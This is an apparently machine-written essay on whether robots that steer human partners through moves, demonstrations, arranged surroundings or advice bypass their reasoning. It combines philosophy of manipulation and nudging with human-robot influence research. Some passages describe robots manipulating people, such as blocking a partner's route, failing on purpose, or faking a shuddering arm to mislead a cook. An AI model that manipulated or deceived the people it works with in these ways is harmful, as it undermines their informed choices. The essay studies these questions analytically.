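# Does Steering a Partner by Actions Rather Than Words Bypass Their Reasoning?

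## Moves, demonstrations, surroundings and advice: the question explained

People who work together change one another's habits, often without discussing it. If a carpenter always takes the near end of a board, the apprentice soon starts walking to the far end. This change in the apprentice's behaviour over repeated work together is called adaptation. If the carpenter takes the near end to get the apprentice to the far end, the carpenter is steering, which means choosing one's own behaviour in order to change how another agent behaves or learns. Steering can use words, most plainly as advice, but it can also use moves, demonstrations or the arrangement of the surroundings.

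Some people worry that steering a person without words bypasses their capacity to respond to reasons. Someone who hears advice can weigh it, question it or refuse it, but someone who finds the workbench rearranged may simply end up doing something different. Philosophers and political theorists were already arguing about this in the early 1980s, over advertising and politics, and a large debate about "nudges" in public policy has grown since around 2009. The worry now matters in robotics too, because engineers build machines that steer people on purpose.

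### One kitchen, five ways to steer

An invented case makes the options easier to compare. A cook and a robot share a small kitchen. The cook fills plates and hands them to the robot, and hot pans come out on the right. The robot's program gives a higher score to handovers on the left, and in that thin sense the robot "wants" plates on the left. The cook currently passes them on the right. The robot could do any of the following:

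- (a) reach for plates only from the left;
- (b) show the left-hand pass slowly while the cook watches;
- (c) stack the clean plates on the left before the shift;
- (d) say "pass on the left";
- (e) say "pass on the left" and add that hot pans come out on the right.

Suppose every version succeeds, and within a week the cook passes on the left each time. An observer who only counted plates could not tell the versions apart, though the cook had different information to act on in each.

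In version (a), the robot doesn't take a plate the cook holds out on the right. Passing on the left becomes her best response, the action that serves her best given what the robot does. She may work this out, or she may gradually shift to the left over forty handovers without thinking about it. Version (b) is a demonstration, an action performed partly so that an observer will learn from it. The slowness is a clue, since the robot could make the same pass faster. Version (c) changes the cook's surroundings but not the handover itself. Versions (d) and (e) are advice, an explicit statement of what someone should do. Only (e) states a reason, a consideration that counts for or against a belief or an action. The pans are just as hot in the other four versions, but the cook has to find that out herself or act without knowing it.

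Even in this small case, an action may prompt more thought than words do. A cook who has taken orders for years may obey (d) immediately, while (a) may make her wonder why the arm never comes round to the right.

### Nudges, defaults and rational agency

Much of the recent philosophical argument concerns cases like the stack of plates, which involve choice architecture, the way options are arranged and presented to someone who chooses. Thaler and Sunstein (2009), in *The Cafeteria*, an excerpt from their book *Nudge*, explain the idea through Carolyn, who decides how a cafeteria arranges its food. She has to put it in some order, and the order can influence what people eat. Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, use Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge: an aspect of choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably, forbids no option and leaves economic incentives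 much as they were. Putting apples at eye level is a nudge, and so is the image of a fly that Amsterdam's Schiphol airport etched into its urinals. The fly cut spillage by 80 percent in the staff's own trials.

Stacking the plates on the left fits this definition because the cook can still carry a plate round to the right. Version (a) fits it badly because a robot that never reaches to the right has in effect removed the right-hand pass. As for advice, Schmidt and Engelen do not count merely giving reasons or information as a nudge, partly because this raises none of the worries that critics have about nudging. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) includes "informational" nudges as a kind of nudge.

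A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. The standard example is a system that treats everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. The stack is close to a default, but the cook still has to lift a plate. A true default in this kitchen would be a sliding tray that starts each shift on the left and stays there unless the cook moves it.

The plates do have to stand somewhere, and defenders of nudging argue that if no neutral arrangement exists, we may as well pick a helpful one. Schmidt and Engelen accept that choice architecture is often unavoidable, but they add that a deliberate arrangement raises worries that an accidental one does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. A man on a packed subway car cannot help bumping into people, but that doesn't make it acceptable for him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

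Rational agency is the capacity to form beliefs and act in response to reasons. Schmidt and Engelen distinguish it from other things people mean by autonomy, and the kitchen example illustrates the differences. The cook keeps all her options when the plates are on the left, so her freedom of choice is intact. She doesn't want to burn herself, so the new habit may well serve ends that are truly her own. Whether she has any say over a machine that rearranges her workplace is a question about power. Rational agency concerns how people decide, whatever their ends, and these points don't settle how she came to pass on the left. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's complaint about nudges concerns rational agency, since he would like to become a better chooser and objects to someone taking advantage of his thoughtlessness, even for his own good.

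Much of the debate assumes dual-process theory, a psychological account on which people have fast, automatic processes ("System 1") and slower, more conscious ones ("System 2"). People use System 2 to deliberate, which means consciously weighing considerations before acting. Reaching for the nearest stack would be a System 1 response, while working out that the pans come out on the right side would take System 2. Critics argue that nudges operate on System 1 and leave out the person's reasoning. Schmidt and Engelen call the theory controversial and arguably oversimplified, though useful as a starting point, and they note that many nudges engage both kinds of process. A seatbelt alarm, for example, draws attention to something the driver has reason to care about. The features said to mark each system also don't always occur together. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*,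 a forum post on this research, gives examples of processes that are unintentional yet controllable, and of people who are conscious of a decision but not of the cue that influenced it. One solution is to define the slow kind by its use of working memory and treat the other features as merely typical of it. Either way, a quick response is by itself weak evidence that reasoning played no part.

### Why robots raise the question

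Some robots now choose their moves by predicting how a person will respond and adapt, so they can steer people in a way that a cupboard that happens to stand on the left cannot. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation these robots share. The robot has a reward function R, which scores outcomes, and a model g, which predicts what the person will do in response to any sequence of robot actions a. It searches for the sequence that makes R(a, g(a)) as large as possible. The robot controls only a, but the score includes the person's predicted response, so a move can win mainly because of the response it will provoke. In the kitchen, reaching to the right gets the next plate sooner. Reaching only from the left takes a few seconds longer now but scores higher over the week, provided g predicts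 that the cook will switch.

Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's policy influential when the robot expects more reward than its earlier policy would have brought and the person behaves differently from before. Neither condition depends on what happened in the person's mind, so the policy would count as influential whether a cook understood the reason for changing or merely fell into a habit.

The model g has to be accurate, but early models assumed that people always respond to the same move in the same way. Sagheb and colleagues tested that assumption with a simulated car that tried to slow other drivers down. Over 36 encounters, the 45 online participants yielded to it less and less, and the 10 people who drove in person learned to get past it. To keep its influence, a planner therefore has to predict how the person's responses will change. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards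 Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, give a robot a learned model of how someone's understanding grows with experience. Earlier, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, argued that a robot that knows something its partner does not should sometimes guide the partner towards a better way of doing the task. In a model they described, the robot may do this by failing on purpose.

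Versions (a) and (c) have counterparts in a video game. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Paired with a human player, the program moved a plate to a counter near its partner, who dropped an onion and plated the soup. In another run, it blocked the way to the onions until its partner turned to the tomatoes, which were worth more. No programmer wrote the plate tactic, and it never appeared in the recordings; the program pieced it together from fragments of ordinary play. Hong and colleagues remark that a perfectly rational partner who knew exactly what to do would not need such tactics. That could mean the tactics exploit a weakness in people's reasoning, but it could equally mean they make up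 for missing information, as a colleague might.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, give several reasons for not having the robot speak. Speech may interrupt another conversation or a second task, and some people have disabilities that make it difficult. A request such as "I want oatmeal" also leaves out the toppings, the liquid and the order of the steps, so the robot would have to ask one question after another. Their robot instead finds out what a person is cooking by steering. It looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and favours moves that both help with the meal and lead to a point where the next step depends on the dish. If salad and stew are both still possible, the robot keeps fetching ingredients the two share and leaves the pan and the bowl alone. Soon the person has nothing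 left to do that fits both dishes, and puts the kale in the pan or the bowl.

### Three questions that people run together

Many people told about version (c) would say that the robot manipulated the cook. That verdict combines three judgments: that the influence bypassed her reasoning, that it was manipulative, and that it was wrong. An influence bypasses someone's reasoning when it changes them without going through their rational agency. Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think objectionable, though philosophers dispute its definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. It treats bypassing as one possible account of what manipulation is, with trickery and pressure as the main rivals.

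Whether an influence bypasses reasoning, whether it is manipulation and whether it is wrong are separate questions. Suppose a robot repeats "left" at every handover until the cook gives in. Nagging is a familiar example of manipulation, yet the cook notices it, knows what it is for, and decides that giving in is worth the quiet. Or suppose the robot uses version (e) in a kitchen where no hot pans come out on the right. That lie is wrong if anything in this kitchen is, but it doesn't bypass the cook's reasoning in the plain sense of the word, because she draws a sensible conclusion from a false premise. A candidate who dresses up for an interview sways the interviewers with something that tells them very little about what the candidate is like on an ordinary workday, and few would call this manipulation. The more common view among philosophers is also that manipulation is not always wrong.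 The encyclopedia's test case is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

Roboticists sometimes focus on a different feature. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to individual users, ties manipulation to whose interests the influence serves. On that account, researchers cannot identify manipulation by detecting influence alone; they have to compare the influence with the user's own goals. Suppose two robots both stack the plates on the left, but one does it to spare the cook's hands and the other does it to spare its own motor, which puts some strain on the cook's back. This test may well count only the second robot as manipulative. Yet whatever the stack does to the cook's reasoning, it does in both cases. Hong and colleagues draw a similar contrast when they call influence a double-edged sword, because a program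 can coach people towards better strategies or push them efficiently towards the wrong objective.

The main subject here is bypassing. Experiments can provide fairly direct evidence about it, because it concerns what happens in a person between the robot's move and the person's response, while judging whether the move is wrong also requires a moral theory. The answer also matters for the other disputes. Schmidt and Engelen argue that the charge that nudges are manipulative largely comes down to complaints about rationality and transparency. But writers who agree that bypassing is the issue mean different things by the word, so the stack of plates bypasses the cook's reasoning on some readings and not on others.

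## What it could mean to bypass someone's reasoning

Philosophers who write about bypassing are usually trying to define manipulation. They propose that an influence is manipulative when it bypasses the target's reasoning, and critics look for counterexamples. Some of these matter less here than in that debate. Open nagging shows that people can manipulate without hiding anything, but a proposal that excludes nagging could still be right about bypassing. A proposal has a more serious problem if it includes an influence that leaves the person reasoning perfectly well, because it has then described something other than bypassing.

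Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, lists the rational capacities that an influence might bypass: revising beliefs in line with basic logic, judging options by one's own beliefs, values and preferences, adjusting all of these in response to new information, and acting on one's judgment about what one has most reason to do. An influence might not engage these capacities, or it might escape the person's notice. It might let them operate but introduce something that isn't a reason, or it might use them and make them work badly. Each of these has served as a reading of "bypassing", and they lead to different verdicts on the kitchen example.

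### Influence with no input from deliberation

An influence literally bypasses deliberation when it produces behaviour without any contribution from deliberation. The usual example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message to drink Coke appears too briefly for anyone to see and the viewer goes and buys one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds hypnosis and behavioural conditioning, but warns that popular accounts, and some philosophical ones, wildly exaggerate how well such methods work. Philosophers have invented clearer cases. In one that Gorin takes from Alfred Mele, a dean wants a professor called Beth to work harder and hires psychologists who brainwash her into a tireless scholar, a change in which her rational capacities play no part.

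This reading is very demanding. The encyclopedia lists ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya, including charm, guilt, gaslighting and the threat to sulk, and none of them cuts out her deliberation altogether. In Gorin's counterexample, a politician called Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and scripture, but he quotes scripture at his rallies so that believers will conclude that he is like them. He has plausibly manipulated anyone who votes for him on that basis. But the trick depends on his listeners' rational capacities, because they have to infer what he believes from what he says and treat that conclusion as a reason to vote for him.

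The case refutes the idea that all manipulation literally bypasses reasoning, but some manipulation still might, perhaps even in the kitchen. If the cook notices that the robot in version (a) refuses plates on the right, and she switches to the left as a result, her deliberation produced the change. If she drifts to the left without thinking about it, the process looks much like conditioning. The robot makes the same moves in both cases, so studying the robot can't show whether the cook's reasoning was bypassed.

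The stack of plates in version (c) is similar. The cook decides to fetch a plate, but she may never decide which side to fetch it from or where to pass it. On this reading, words are less likely to bypass her reasoning, but they still can. A cook who has to understand "pass on the left" before she can follow it is doing some thinking, but after years of taking orders she may act on the words without weighing anything. A cook who studies the slow demonstration in version (b) in order to learn is also thinking, while one who copies the movement without noticing is not.

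### Influence the person does not notice

Many writers use a weaker condition, that the influence has to escape the person's conscious attention. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early version in 1981, in which the targets of manipulation don't know or don't understand how someone is influencing them. In the best-known version, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. They add that the influence is intentional and exploits some weakness in how people decide.

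Susser and colleagues support their view mainly by contrasting manipulation with persuasion and coercion. Persuasion offers reasons, coercion removes the alternatives, and the target of either usually knows what is going on. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, likewise observes that coercion typically depends on transparency, since the target has to know about the threat. People who discover that they were manipulated, by contrast, feel played, and find that they hadn't understood their own motives. Susser and colleagues explain that noticing an influence matters because people can then take it into account when they decide. Whether knowing has that effect is partly an empirical question, which experiments on disclosed nudges have tested.

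Nagging and guilt trips are the standard objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, cite a similar point from the philosopher Anne Barnhill: we can be fully aware that someone is trying to make us feel guilty, and still feel guilty and act on it. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert influence. They say a person who does it often may deserve to be called manipulative, but strictly speaking has manipulated someone only if the target was unaware of the strategy. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it is hard to believe about nagging, which works because the target can't ignore it.

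Jongepier and Klenk describe a subtler defense of the hidden-influence account, which distinguishes kinds of awareness. Someone may know what Netflix's auto-play is for and yet, in another sense, not know it while engrossed in a series. This distinction protects the account from some counterexamples but makes it hard to test, because a person who can describe the influence correctly may still count as unaware of it.

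Lies are harder to classify as bypassing, because they work through the victim's reasoning, as the lie about hot pans does. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of hidden influence. In their own example, someone gets their partner to clean the house by inventing a visit from the partner's mother, and the partner makes a rational decision based on a false belief. So an influence can be hidden without bypassing rational agency. Barnhill's guilt trip suggests that even an open influence can move people in a way their judgment doesn't control.

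To apply the account to the kitchen, we must decide what has to be hidden. The cook can see the stack of plates and where the arm goes, but she may not see how they affect her or what the robot's goal is. Susser and colleagues judge that placing healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because it uses a bias and is meant to work outside awareness. They judge that nutrition labels are not manipulative, because labels encourage people to slow down and reflect. By analogy, the stack would count as hidden influence. But under their definition, it also matters whether the person could easily have discovered the influence, and a cook who wondered why she now passes on the left could find out by looking at the plates.

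With version (a), she would probably notice the influence within a few handovers, since a refused plate is hard to miss. She might well miss its purpose, though, and blame the arm's behaviour on a stiff joint. Some philosophers, including Radim Belohrad, hold that the influencer's intention is what manipulation hides. If so, (a) and (c) both remain hidden until someone tells the cook how the robot scores handovers. The demonstration and the two kinds of advice are open on any version of the account, provided the robot's actual goal is the one it appears to have.

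### Non-rational influences on a decision

Someone may deliberate, and know that they are deliberating, but still be swayed by something that isn't a reason. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, wrote that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If perverting a decision means bringing in non-rational factors, then an influence can bypass *rational* deliberation while the person still deliberates.

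One of Gorin's medical cases fits this reading well. Ms. Jackson is ninety, has perhaps six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for a minor ailment. Her doctor thinks it would be futile and does not plan to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. Ninety percent of patients who have the treatment survive. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent do not, and she decides it is too risky. She considered accurate information calmly, but the two phrasings describe the same odds, so the choice between them gives her no reason for or against the treatment. In Gorin's story, she would have kept demanding it if the doctor had told her the survival rate instead.

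Non-rational influence is common, and much of it seems fine. Graphic warnings about smoking or texting while driving can work on people who already know the facts the pictures convey, yet the warnings don't seem obviously manipulative. Sunstein's opening puzzle cases include the cigarette warnings and a hotel that advertises rooms at $200 but leaves out $90 in compulsory fees. Most readers will probably feel differently about the two. Moral persuasion often appeals to feeling as well. Someone who invokes the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine being on the receiving end, and the imagined feeling may move the listener more than any new fact.

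An obvious fix is to count emotions as rational when they fit their object. Anger is a reasonable response to injustice, as Jongepier and Klenk point out, and fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer. This seems right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we then have to say which appeals to emotion are legitimate. That is close to the question we wanted to answer by using the idea of bypassing.

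Gorin also gives a case in which the non-rational factor helps. A severely depressed patient finds it hard to choose what, in her own considered judgment, she ought to choose, and her doctor phrases the options so that the framing effect leads her to choose it. Gorin describes the framing as a kind of proxy for rational capacities that the depression has weakened. On the present reading, the doctor still bypasses her reasoning, though she may well be grateful for it. A person's reasoning can therefore be bypassed in this sense even when they make the choice that good reasoning would have led them to.

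Whether the robot bypasses the cook's reasoning in the kitchen depends on what counts as a reason. If the stack on the left saves her a few steps, that is a small reason to use it. If the stack merely catches her eye, that is not a reason, although the philosopher Neil Levy argues that nudges themselves can give reasons. In version (a), the fact that the robot won't take plates on the right is an excellent reason to pass on the left, but the pull of a habit is not a reason. The slow demonstration is evidence that the left-hand pass is possible and perhaps easier than it looked. A bare instruction gives her a reason if the robot is usually right about such things, but if she goes along because of its commanding tone, she isn't responding to that reason. Only the mention of hot pans gives her a plain reason regardless of her habits or her opinion of the robot, and even then she has to believe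 it.

### Reasoning that responds worse to reasons

The remaining reading starts from cases like the scripture-quoting politician. Perhaps the manipulator relies on the victim's reasoning but corrupts it. Gorin calls this subversion and spends most of his paper trying to say what it would involve.

The simplest idea is that bypassing someone's reasoning means actively interfering with it. For example, a friend reluctantly agrees to go with you to the opening of a play. Halfway there, the friend stirs up your compulsion to check the stove, so you turn back and you both miss the play. You had decided to go, but the friend put you in a state of mind where you couldn't act on your decision. Ms. Jackson's doctor didn't interfere in this way, and only made use of a weakness that was already there.

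So Gorin tries a definition by function, on which the rational capacities exist to help people achieve their ends, and to subvert them is to stop them from serving that function. This covers both the stove and the doctor, but it misses the case of James, who stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes that life would not be worth living without God. James presents him with the strongest arguments he can find against God's existence, and after a period of reflection Jacques kills himself. Nothing prevented Jacques from reasoning from his beliefs to his action. One could answer that the rational capacities also serve to guide people to what they really have reason to do, whatever they believe. On that view, James exploited a mistake that Jacques had already made about what follows from atheism.

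Gorin argues that even the wider definition fails, because manipulators can use good reasons. In one example, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. They spend that time winning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments, but have to leave the country before telling the lie. In another, a presidential candidate who cares only about greenhouse gases adopts whatever other policies are most popular, argues for them well, and wins the votes of people who mostly oppose her plans for emissions. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular policies are also the correct ones. The candidate example is open to doubt, since her voters lacked a fact they would have wanted to know. The planned lie is harder to dismiss, because you had good reason to trust the advice and benefited from it, yet you would still feel manipulated if you found a diary describing the plan.

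Several philosophers have since defined manipulation by its bad effect on reasoning, without requiring that it bypass reasoning. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some of it, uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. This would exclude cigarette warnings whose pictures make a smoker give lung cancer its proper weight, because they improve the smoker's deliberation. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. On Renzo's account, the person's capacity to respond to reasons survives, and the manipulator exploits it. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation more loosely, as not respecting the capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This definition also allows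 that the capacity survives, since a liar fails to respect a capacity that the lie depends on.

Gorin's later proposal, from 2018, belongs in this family, but it defines manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it damages the target's rationality. This definition fits the planned lie, where the advice was good but the schemer didn't give it for that reason.

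Whether "bypassing" is a suitable name for this is debatable, and Renzo, for one, would reject it. It does capture one worry critics have about steering, which is that people end up less responsive to reasons than they were. But the encyclopedia raises the question of which reasons count. Suppose a cook hasn't noticed the hot pans and believes the right-hand pass is simply quicker. Her beliefs give her reason to pass on the right, though the facts give her reason to pass on the left. A stack that gets her to pass on the left improves her response to the facts and worsens her response to her beliefs. Until somebody says which of these matters, we can't tell from this account whether the stack has made her less responsive to reasons.

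If the facts matter, all five versions lead the cook to do what she has reason to do. Renzo's clause about acting for the wrong reason complicates this. Suppose a new oven means that hot pans start coming out on the left. The cook who heard about the pans in version (e) will change sides, while the cook who merely got used to the stack will keep passing on the left until she burns herself. Before the new oven, she was doing the right thing, but not because of the hot pans. Still, Renzo's account requires an intention to make someone fall short, and a robot that merely scores left-hand passes has no such intention.

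The verdict on the stack changes if passing on the left strains her back and the convenience of the plates keeps her from paying attention to the strain. Even then, version (a) is different. The robot has made her options worse by refusing plates on the right, so passing on the left really is her best response.

### Tricks, pressure and blocked routes

Two rival accounts explain manipulation without the idea of bypassing. One treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is on something less relevant to the choice. Barnhill's version adds that the results are typically not in the manipulated person's interest. The model case is Iago,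 who gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

The trickery account clearly counts misleading moves as bypassing someone's reasoning. Suppose the robot's arm works properly, but it shudders each time it starts towards the right, and the cook concludes that a joint is failing. Her reasoning is sensible, but the robot has still tricked her, using no more words than an honest demonstration would. The robot that fails on purpose in Nikolaidis and colleagues' model is harder to judge. Its partner has been misled if they conclude that the robot can't do the task. But they may instead conclude that this way of doing the task goes badly, which may be true, and then the staged failure works more like a demonstration.

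Blocking someone's route doesn't have to involve a trick. When the *Overcooked* program that Hong and colleagues trained blocked its partner's way to the onions, the partner really couldn't reach them. The account of manipulation as pressure fits this case better than the account of it as trickery. In an early version from medical ethics, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will cause displeasure. The patient is neither convinced nor forced, but takes the drug because saying no would be awkward. On this view, influence of this moderate strength is manipulation, and it becomes coercion when the pressure is so strong that nobody could reasonably be expected to resist.

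Blocking a partner's route is therefore manipulation if going round takes extra time or effort, and coercion if no way round is worth taking. Version (a) is probably close to coercion, at least as Susser and colleagues define it, since the robot leaves the cook only one pass that works. Sunstein's narrower definition, which requires actual or threatened force, would exclude it. Calling the robot's action manipulation or coercion doesn't imply that anything has gone wrong with the cook's reasoning. Most defenders of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, so the account doesn't help with the case of the shuddering arm.

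One could also deny that blocking manipulates a person at all. In a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The officer believes him and brings him in. The psychiatrist doesn't believe him, but hospital rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. The man changed the officer's beliefs but only the psychiatrist's situation. Claudia Mills prefers to keep the word "manipulation" for what the man did to the officer, so by her usage a robot that blocks the onions isn't manipulating the person.

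Changing someone's surroundings is not always easy to distinguish from tricking them, though. Iago does both when he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello jealous. Plates on the left could work the same way if the cook took them as a sign that the head chef wanted everything on that side.

The trickery account has trouble explaining nagging, which involves no trick, and the pressure account has trouble explaining Iago, who applies no pressure. More recently, Noggle (2025) combined the two by proposing that manipulation always induces a mistake. Trickery does this by producing a faulty state of mind, and pressure does it by making people give in against their own better judgment. On this view, a cook who gives in to the robot's nagging because peace and quiet is worth it to her has made no mistake, so the robot hasn't manipulated her. Whether pressure usually works through weakness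 of will is an open question.

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects that manipulators often aren't trying to cause mistakes. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad in front wants diners to eat salad, and doesn't care whether they reason badly. Klenk defines manipulation as this lack of care, in which the manipulator doesn't choose a method for how well it reveals reasons to the other person.

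When a robot chooses its moves by predicted reward, the score R(a, g(a)) need not include anything about whether the person comes to see a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of negligence requires a mind. If it doesn't, then by Klenk's test such a robot manipulates the cook even when it tells her truthfully about the hot pans, because it would have said anything else that scored equally well. The test concerns how an influencer chooses its methods, so it can't distinguish a cook who has heard a good reason from one who has drifted into a habit. The question about bypassing depends on that difference.

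### Verdicts on the kitchen

The table applies the four readings to the five versions, with a sixth row for the lie about hot pans. It assumes that hot pans come out on the right in the other rows, and that nobody has told the cook how the robot scores handovers. The verdicts come from applying the definitions, and the people who proposed them might dispute some of the results.

| What the robot does | No input from deliberation | Hidden from the person | Non-rational factor decides | Worse response to reasons |
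|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Reaches only from the left | Yes if she drifts into it; no if she works it out | No, unless its purpose must be visible too | Yes if habit decides; no if she responds to the refusals | No: the left is now her best response |
| (b) Shows the left-hand pass slowly | No, unless she copies without noticing | No | No, if she treats it as evidence | No |
| (c) Stacks plates on the left | Yes for the choice of side, if she never considers it | Plausibly, though she could easily find out | Yes if the stack just catches her eye; no if it saves her steps | No while the left is safer; yes if convenience hides a harm |
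| (d) Says "pass on the left" | No, unless she obeys by reflex | No | Yes if the tone decides; no if she has grounds to trust it | No |
| (e) Says so and mentions the hot pans | No | No | No | No |
| (e) with a false reason | No | Yes | No: she reasons from a false belief | Yes |

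## Whether arranging a choice can give someone reasons

The stack of plates is the hardest kitchen case to judge, because it blocks nothing and the cook can see it. Critics of nudging would still say that it bypasses her reasoning. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine describes their objection, which is that we treat people as autonomous when we give them reasons, whereas nudges take advantage of supposedly irrational heuristics (rules of thumb) and biases.

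Many defenders of nudging agree with its critics that it bypasses reasoning. Thaler and Sunstein call people "somewhat mindless, passive decision makers" and argue that since our surroundings influence us anyway, somebody may as well arrange them to our benefit. Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, disagrees with both sides. He argues that a well-designed nudge gives people reasons, and that most nudges bypass reasoning no more than philosophical arguments do.

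### Levy's argument from function

The argument starts by defining a reasoning mechanism as any mental process whose function is to respond appropriately to reasons. To respond appropriately to a reason is to become more or less inclined to do something, or more or less confident of something, to a degree that fits how strong the reason is. The process need not be slow or conscious, and the person need not be able to name the reason afterwards.

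Levy identifies a reasoning mechanism by its function. A smoke alarm that goes off when toast burns is still a fire detector, because its function is to detect fires. Levy can likewise call a mental process a reasoning mechanism even if it sometimes responds to things that aren't reasons.

Levy then argues that many automatic processes have this function. He cites studies in which expert handball players chose worse options when they had more time to think, and in which people who analysed their reasons predicted basketball results less accurately than people who went with their first impression. Many animals that supposedly can't reflect also seem to update their expectations much as probability theory recommends. Levy needs these findings to show only that unreflective processes can be intelligent. They don't show that quick judgment is generally better.

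One objection is that automatic processes are inflexible. A rubber snake still looks alarming to someone who knows it is rubber. Levy answers that conscious reasoning can be just as inflexible. Most people can't refute a moderately sophisticated climate sceptic, and may still find the sceptic's argument powerful while knowing that its conclusion is false. Another objection is that automatic processes evolved for a different world, so people worry too much about terrorism and too little about heart disease. Levy accepts this, but says that conscious reasoning also fails when it gets bad inputs, as it does with fake news, and that the remedy in both cases is better inputs.

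The last step is that nudges supply inputs to these processes, by making a consideration more noticeable or by hinting that someone recommends an option. If that is right, a nudge with a good reason behind it resembles a good argument, while one with a bad reason behind it resembles a lie. Levy concedes that there may be exceptions. Priming, in which exposure to a word or an image affects later behaviour, might bias a process without giving it any evidence.

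### The trouble with ballot papers

Levy discusses ballot papers, which look like a hard case for his view. Candidates at the top of the list gain a small advantage. In Australia, where voting is compulsory and voters must number every candidate, some people number them from top to bottom, which is known as the donkey vote. By one estimate, donkey votes make up 0.7 percent of all votes, enough to decide some seats. Yet officials order the names alphabetically or by lot, so a candidate's position carries no information about their quality.

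The philosopher John Doris uses this effect to argue that people often fail to act as agents. On his test, a cause defeats someone's agency if they wouldn't recognise it as a reason once they knew about it. Few voters would accept that a candidate being first on the list was a reason to choose her. Levy objects that the test relies on people's untrained opinions about their own minds to settle the question. He would rather look at what the process behind the choice responds to.

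He agrees that being listed first is not a good reason to vote for anyone. Drawing on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, he suggests that voters treat the order as an implicit recommendation. Following recommendations is sensible for someone who knows little about the options, and the effect is strongest among voters who know little. On this account, a normally sensible process gives the wrong result on ballot papers, just as a smoke alarm does when toast sets it off.

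Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, sympathises with Levy's conclusion but asks what would count as a misfire. A tobacco advertisement can make it vivid that attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy can call that another misfire, but unless we know independently how the process works, he could say the same about any counterexample. We can open an alarm's casing to see what its sensor detects, but for the mind Levy relies on features such as speed and lack of effort, which Parmer calls symptoms of a mechanism, not a description of it.

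Parmer mentions another explanation of the ballot effect. Voters may go down the list trying to recall something in favour of each candidate, and stop when they get tired. If so, they aren't treating the order as a recommendation. The stronger effect among uninformed voters doesn't settle which explanation is right, since those voters may also care little about the election.

The idea of an implicit recommendation is more plausible for framing. People don't usually think it irrational to choose a dish because the waiter recommended it, even if they would otherwise have ordered something else. Levy says it can likewise be rational to follow a recommendation implied by a choice of words. Ms. Jackson's doctor, who thought her treatment futile, gave her the death rate, while a doctor who favoured it would probably have given her the survival rate. So she may have learned her doctor's opinion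 from the phrasing after all. We can't tell from her decision whether she did or was merely frightened by the mention of death.

An experiment with lung specialists leaves a similar doubt. When researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a CT scan, 54 percent ordered one. When they said the scan was already ordered but not yet done, 71 percent let the order stand. The researchers considered this a bias, because the earlier order should have been irrelevant to the clinical question. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is evidence about whether the patient needs a scan. It can be, but the figures would be the same if doctors simply couldn't be bothered to cancel. Repeating the experiment with an order placed by computer error would help separate the two explanations.

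### Evidence that people read defaults as recommendations

Researchers have studied defaults more directly, and defaults certainly affect choices. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2020) describes a meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues that pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. *Framing the Default* (2024) gives its average effect as 0.68 standard deviations. The usual explanations are that switching takes effort, that people prefer to keep things as they are, and that they take the default as a recommendation. Only the last supports Levy's claim about recommendations, though avoiding a tedious form can also be a good reason to keep the default.

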